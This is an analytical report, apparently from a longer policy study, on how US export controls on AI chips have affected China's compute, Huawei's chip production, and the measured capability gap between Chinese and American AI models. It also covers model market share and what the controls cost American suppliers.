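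A statute would also be harder to reverse. The administration wrote this rule during a scandal, without consulting the industry, and it could withdraw the rule just as quickly in the next round of trade talks. So could another administration. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects industry to comment mainly on the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers. Operators with existing Chinese customers will have less than a month between the comment deadline and the end of their 90 days, so most of them will have to apply for licenses or give up the customers before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

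## What the controls have done to China's AI and to the American lead

China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet in 2026 its best models were only about four to eight months behind the best American ones. People on both sides of the dispute over export controls quote these numbers, but the numbers can't settle it because nobody can observe how China's AI would have developed if China had been free to buy Nvidia's chips.

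### Comparisons in place of an experiment

A simple comparison of China before and after October 2022 cannot isolate the effect of the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after BIS published its rules that month, and American companies then began to spend far more on chips. A change in China's position since then could come from the controls, that spending or both. The controls also took effect gradually, since Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until October 2023 and the H20 until April 2025.

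Analysts can also model the supply chain by adding up the machines, wafers and memory that Chinese factories have and estimating how many AI chips they could make with and without foreign parts. The results depend on many assumptions, but readers can check each one.

Economists usually compare companies that an export control affected with similar companies that it did not. This method works for the share prices of American suppliers but works badly for Chinese AI as a whole, because there is only one China and so no control group.

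Chinese managers know best how a chip shortage affects their work, and several have described it. But they have reasons to exaggerate the shortage when they want chips from officials and to play it down when they talk to investors.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest dividing the abilities of Chinese models into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The other part comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and similar routes. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American developers slowed down. A laboratory that relied on copying would then slow down too, while one that relied on its own research would catch up. The two parts are hard to separate in practice, because a laboratory needs good engineers to make use of distilled answers.

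### Shares of the world's compute

Epoch AI used customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where AI chips have gone. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

China's share is smaller when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's computing power from leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more than all Chinese companies combined. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024.

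Smuggling explains much of the difference between a 5% and a 10% Chinese share of the world's AI compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. China's legal imports and its own production came to about 1.2 million by the end of 2025, or 7%. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents raises the share to 11%. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and every 170,000 H100-equivalents they rent adds a percentage point to the share China uses.

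These estimates somewhat overstate the performance of Chinese chips. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, analysts calculate H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. The calculation leaves out memory and software, and Huawei is behind Nvidia in both.

Chinese compute is also less concentrated in very large sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2. The site could still perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. But its chips and servers draw 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while the GB300s planned for Saudi Arabia need about 0.8. China can build power stations quickly, so the extra electricity is more an expense for Huawei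 than a barrier.

China would probably have less compute than the United States even without export controls, because its AI companies have less money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic.

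Lack of money can't explain all of it, though. By May 2026, companies had applied to send 3.4 million American chips to China. If all of them were H200s, they would equal a fifth of the world's AI compute. Some applicants surely asked for more than they expected to get, but even half as many chips would have roughly doubled China's compute. The controls, and later the Chinese government's own import limits, kept nearly all of them out.

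### Huawei, SMIC and the memory shortage

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, now manufactures most of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia sold 4.5 million in 2025 and should sell 5.9 million in 2026. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in computing power is far larger. Huawei's 2026 output would be equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei would thus produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of the estimated range.

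The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many AI chips China can make. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of HBM before BIS restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI calculated Huawei's 2026 production from the memory available for each type of chip.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
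| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chips with foreign memory make up over two fifths of Huawei's compute in 2026, measured by rated speed. The stockpile of that memory should run out during the year. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM after that, it could make only about a million H100-equivalents a year even by 2028, when Nvidia may be making nearly a hundred million.

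Huawei is also held back by SMIC, which has to make chips without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for Rubin, its next generation of chips.

SMIC does not publish its yields, meaning the share of its dies (individual pieces of silicon) that work. Huawei's designs give a clue. Each 910C contained two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them reportedly from TSMC. For the 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei cut the dies to about 400 square millimetres. A standard approximation for the share of working dies is

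Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. If D were 0.2, only 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. The value of D here is only an example, but the formula shows why a chipmaker with a high defect rate would choose small dies, even though each finished chip is then slower.

Huawei's newest chips perform 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100. The B300, Nvidia's best chip in early 2026, is almost seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 at 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. Huawei's first chip with roughly the speed of Nvidia's B200 should arrive in late 2028, four years after the B200.

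Huawei's position looks better by other measures. Epoch AI thinks a 950DT might cost about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip would offer 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but no more memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth matters most for running models. Huawei also connects more chips into one system than Nvidia does, 384 now and 8,192 in a product due at the end of 2026. It has not published the figures needed to judge how well chips at opposite ends of such a system can exchange data.

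The memory shortage should ease as Chinese suppliers grow. CXMT set aside about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and analysts expect 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI breaks down Nvidia's advantage over what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM as follows:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
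| Combined | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |

Chinese production is growing faster than Nvidia's, but from a much smaller base. Even if China's memory industry expanded much faster than analysts expect, Huawei would make only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028. China's total would be higher, since Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others also design AI chips, though they compete with Huawei for the same memory.

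Chinese companies have few AI chips to spare for export. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered older Ascend chips, in the low thousands, to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not yet closed a deal. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a system with 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. So far the Framework's supporters have been right about Chinese supply, although without quotas most foreign buyers had little reason to look beyond Nvidia.

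### The gap between the best models

Chinese developers have not fallen steadily further behind, despite having much less compute. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability and finds that every model at the top since 2023 has been American. Through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government makes its own measurements through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI downloads Chinese open-weight models, runs them on its own servers and compares them with American models. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability at the same time. On CAISI's scale, a model with 400 more points than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half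 of a set of equally hard tasks, a model with 400 more points should solve about 91%.

CAISI used this method to estimate that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the leading American models. Two months later the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. At hacking tasks it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

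The Commerce Department also administers the export controls and promotes American AI, so it has an interest in the result. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying "American AI dominates". Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has less at stake and gets similar numbers. It compares open-weight models, the best of which are now mostly Chinese, with closed ones on hacking tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026, and has "broadly held" since. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after the release of the Anthropic model it matched on three simulated networks.

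| Measured by | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average; range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 for hacking |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models at hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

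The gap between American and Chinese models has stayed about the same or narrowed slightly since 2023. Estimates for 2026 differ mainly because they use different tests and because a new Chinese release can shorten the gap overnight.

Chinese developers usually rate their models higher than outside testers do. Moonshot compared its July 2026 model, Kimi K3, with the best American models, such as Claude Fable, according to Chris McGuire's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well below those models at hacking. DeepSeek's V4 Pro also did worse in CAISI's tests than in the company's own report, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

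Some analysts give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a gap of 6% for June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) was reporting about 3%.

The gap between two models' scores shrinks when a test is too easy. On problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.7%. CAISI also has an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in another language. On that test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Developers can't train for a test they have never seen, so the second result is the better guide to how far apart the two models are.

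### Does efficiency defeat the controls?

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that overcame the controls by using chips well. Its technical report put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments and does not show what a company must spend to own a cluster, but many people took it for the full cost of the model.

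Epoch AI also publishes estimates of training compute, which allow a better test of the claim. It labels its estimates for Grok 3 and Kimi "likely" and its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative".

| Model | Developer | Released | Training operations | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
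| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the compute, so developers clearly can differ widely in how efficiently they use their chips. But American developers can be efficient too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b matched R1 with a similar amount of compute. OpenAI used about sixteen times as much compute for GPT-5, which Moonshot had still not matched three months later.

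Efficient methods therefore do more to help a company follow a leader with many more chips than to help it overtake that leader. The final training run also uses only part of the compute that goes into a model, since researchers first have to try out many ideas.

Chip supply alone does not explain which companies do well, either. The French company Mistral could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford, yet its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 134.9, lower than DeepSeek had scored in January. Mistral is small, and this was not necessarily the best it could do. Still, the comparison suggests that Chinese laboratories have talent and methods that would probably put them closer to American laboratories if they could also buy chips freely.

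Chinese managers, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, say much the same. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports a more cautious mood in January 2026. That month Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years.

DeepSeek has also struggled to train on Huawei's chips. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, it could not complete a training run for its planned R2 model, and it went back to Nvidia. Other companies report more success. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible, along with leaked remarks by Liang about Huawei's hardware.

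The rule on renting chips abroad may delay model releases. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The average age of a company's newest model is half the interval between releases, so going from six months to 12 would by itself add about three months to Moonshot's average lag.

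The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the American measures are already delaying releases, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Data centers with existing Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a license, and the article appeared only a week after the rule took effect. Any delay at that point must have come mostly from operators who acted before their deadline or from OpenAI's and Anthropic's steps against distillation.

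### Which models the world uses

A smaller gap matters more if foreign users switch to Chinese models. The RAND study *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) tracked visits to the main American and Chinese chatbot websites in 135 countries. Monthly visits rose from about 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025, when American models received about 93% of them.

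DeepSeek's R1 raised Chinese models' market share from 3% to 13% in two months. The share had fallen to at most 7% by August 2025, although it passed 20% in 11 countries and 10% in 30. Their gains were largest in developing countries and in countries with close ties to China.

Wang and Siler-Evans also looked at why people choose a model. Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones, but most people use free versions and never see the price. American models used to support more languages, but that advantage has largely disappeared. China's embassies do more to promote AI than American ones, but the researchers doubt this influences ordinary users.

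Website visits leave out much of the use of open-weight models. A bank in Jakarta that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers, for example, never visits a Chinese website. Downloads capture some of this use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues at MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere, examined downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of new open models and American developers for just under 16%. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because one copy can serve a million people and another can go unused.

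The United States thus has a very large lead in chatbots and has probably lost its lead in open models. Export controls can't do much about that loss, because they don't restrict publishing or downloading models. They may even have contributed to it, because a Chinese company that is short of chips has trouble serving foreign customers itself but can publish its weights and let them run the model on their own chips. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, want the United States to support its own open models and to "recalibrate" export controls as part of the same strategy.

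The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) connects China's open models with its industrial strength. If factories and robot makers adopt these models widely, China could make large economic gains from AI without having the best model. Neither the gap in months nor the share of website visits would measure those gains.

### What the controls cost companies

The best-known estimate of the effect on American suppliers comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva of the New York Fed and several universities. It covers American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. In the weeks after the announcement, the suppliers' shares did about 2.5% worse than expected, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. The suppliers also earned lower profits, borrowed less from banks and employed fewer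 people. Many ended relationships with Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced their Chinese customers with others at home or in friendly countries.

The study covers all kinds of technology, and mostly controls that predate the AI boom, so it is a poor guide to Nvidia. In the quarter ending in July 2025, Nvidia sold no H20s in China, and its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion from the quarter before, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Its total data-center chip revenue still grew by 50% from a year earlier. This fits the argument that losing one market costs Nvidia little while other buyers are waiting for its chips.

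The effect on Chinese innovation is harder to measure. In *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (2024), Han, Jiang and Mei used patents to track how far Chinese and American technology had separated. In fields where the two had separated more, Chinese companies filed more patents but were less productive and less valuable. This fits the idea that a country cut off from foreign technology works hard to reinvent what it used to buy. But the patents predate the AI chip controls, and many Chinese patents have little commercial value.

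### Do the controls bite late, or speed up substitution?

Supporters often argue that the controls' effect builds up over time. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* notes that OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4 and that a leading model in 2030 could need millions. A country can smuggle or stockpile 25,000 chips, but hardly millions. Stockpiles also hid the effect of the controls for several years. Chinese developers trained their 2024 and 2025 models largely on chips they had bought legally, and Huawei built its chips with memory it had bought before the ban. If this argument is right, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen in 2027 and 2028.

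The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei support that, but not the article's claim that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. A hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

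The opposing argument, also made in the debate over the H200, is that the controls created a market for Chinese chips. Huawei gained customers who find faults in its products and show it early what new models will need. Epoch AI calls this a "flywheel" and thinks it could help Huawei improve faster than its chips' specifications suggest, though the process has barely started.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes the same change, with Chinese chips already running popular models and beginning to train others. A Huawei executive went further in August 2025, claiming that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. But Huawei was itself selling Chinese chips, and Chinese buyers were still paying well above the normal price for smuggled American ones.

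It is also unclear how much of the substitution the controls caused. China had subsidised its chip industry for years, and SMIC was already making a 7-nanometre-class chip by the summer of 2022, before the October rules. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes a Chinese strategy that covers everything from chips to the use of AI (Chan, 2026). Chinese officials also have their own reasons to want domestic chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption of the chip supply. In 2026, when Washington was willing to sell H200s, Chinese officials kept most of the licensed chips out of the mainland, which protected Huawei.

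Both arguments can be true for a while, because the controls can make Chinese production grow quickly while it is still far too small to replace what China can't buy. On Epoch AI's figures, this will be the case until at least 2028. The disagreement is about the 2030s and, as in the dispute over the tiers, about how soon the most important AI systems will arrive. Someone who expects them by 2028 can accept a stronger Huawei in 2032 in exchange for a few years' advantage.

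### How falling costs wear down a control

Sytsma's economic model for RAND, published in August 2026, shows how falling costs weaken controls on dangerous AI capabilities. In the model, someone acquires a capability when it is worth more to them than it costs. Export controls raise the cost, which stops those who were only just willing to pay. As the underlying cost falls, more people find the capability worth acquiring despite the controls, and officials have more people to monitor. The system fails if this monitoring grows beyond what the government can sustain.

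Sytsma finds that such a system fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Governments can gain time by using enforcement methods that do not become much more expensive as the number of people to watch grows.

A simpler calculation shows what this could mean for the gap between the United States and China. Suppose the cost of reproducing a model falls by two thirds every year, and that controls multiply the cost for Chinese developers by k. They then have to wait until falling costs have cancelled out the increase, which takes

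delay = log k ÷ log 3 years

| Extra cost | k | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lower premium for smuggled chips | 1.5 | 4 months |
| Higher premium for smuggled chips | 2 | 8 months |
| Using Huawei's chips at Epoch AI's assumed prices | 3.4 | 13 months |

The first two results are close to the measured gap of four to eight months. That is partly coincidence, because chips are only part of the cost of a model, and Chinese developers would probably lag somewhat without controls. The calculation also assumes that anyone who pays the higher price gets the chips, but a large Chinese developer's main problem is that it can't get enough at any price.

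The formula helps explain why China, despite its smaller share of compute, has not fallen steadily further behind. If the factor by which the controls raise costs stays constant, so does the delay in months. The delay grows only if that factor grows, for example because smugglers find fewer chips to sell, foreign data centers turn Chinese customers away, or Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. It shrinks if Chinese chips catch up or Washington allows the sale of better American ones.
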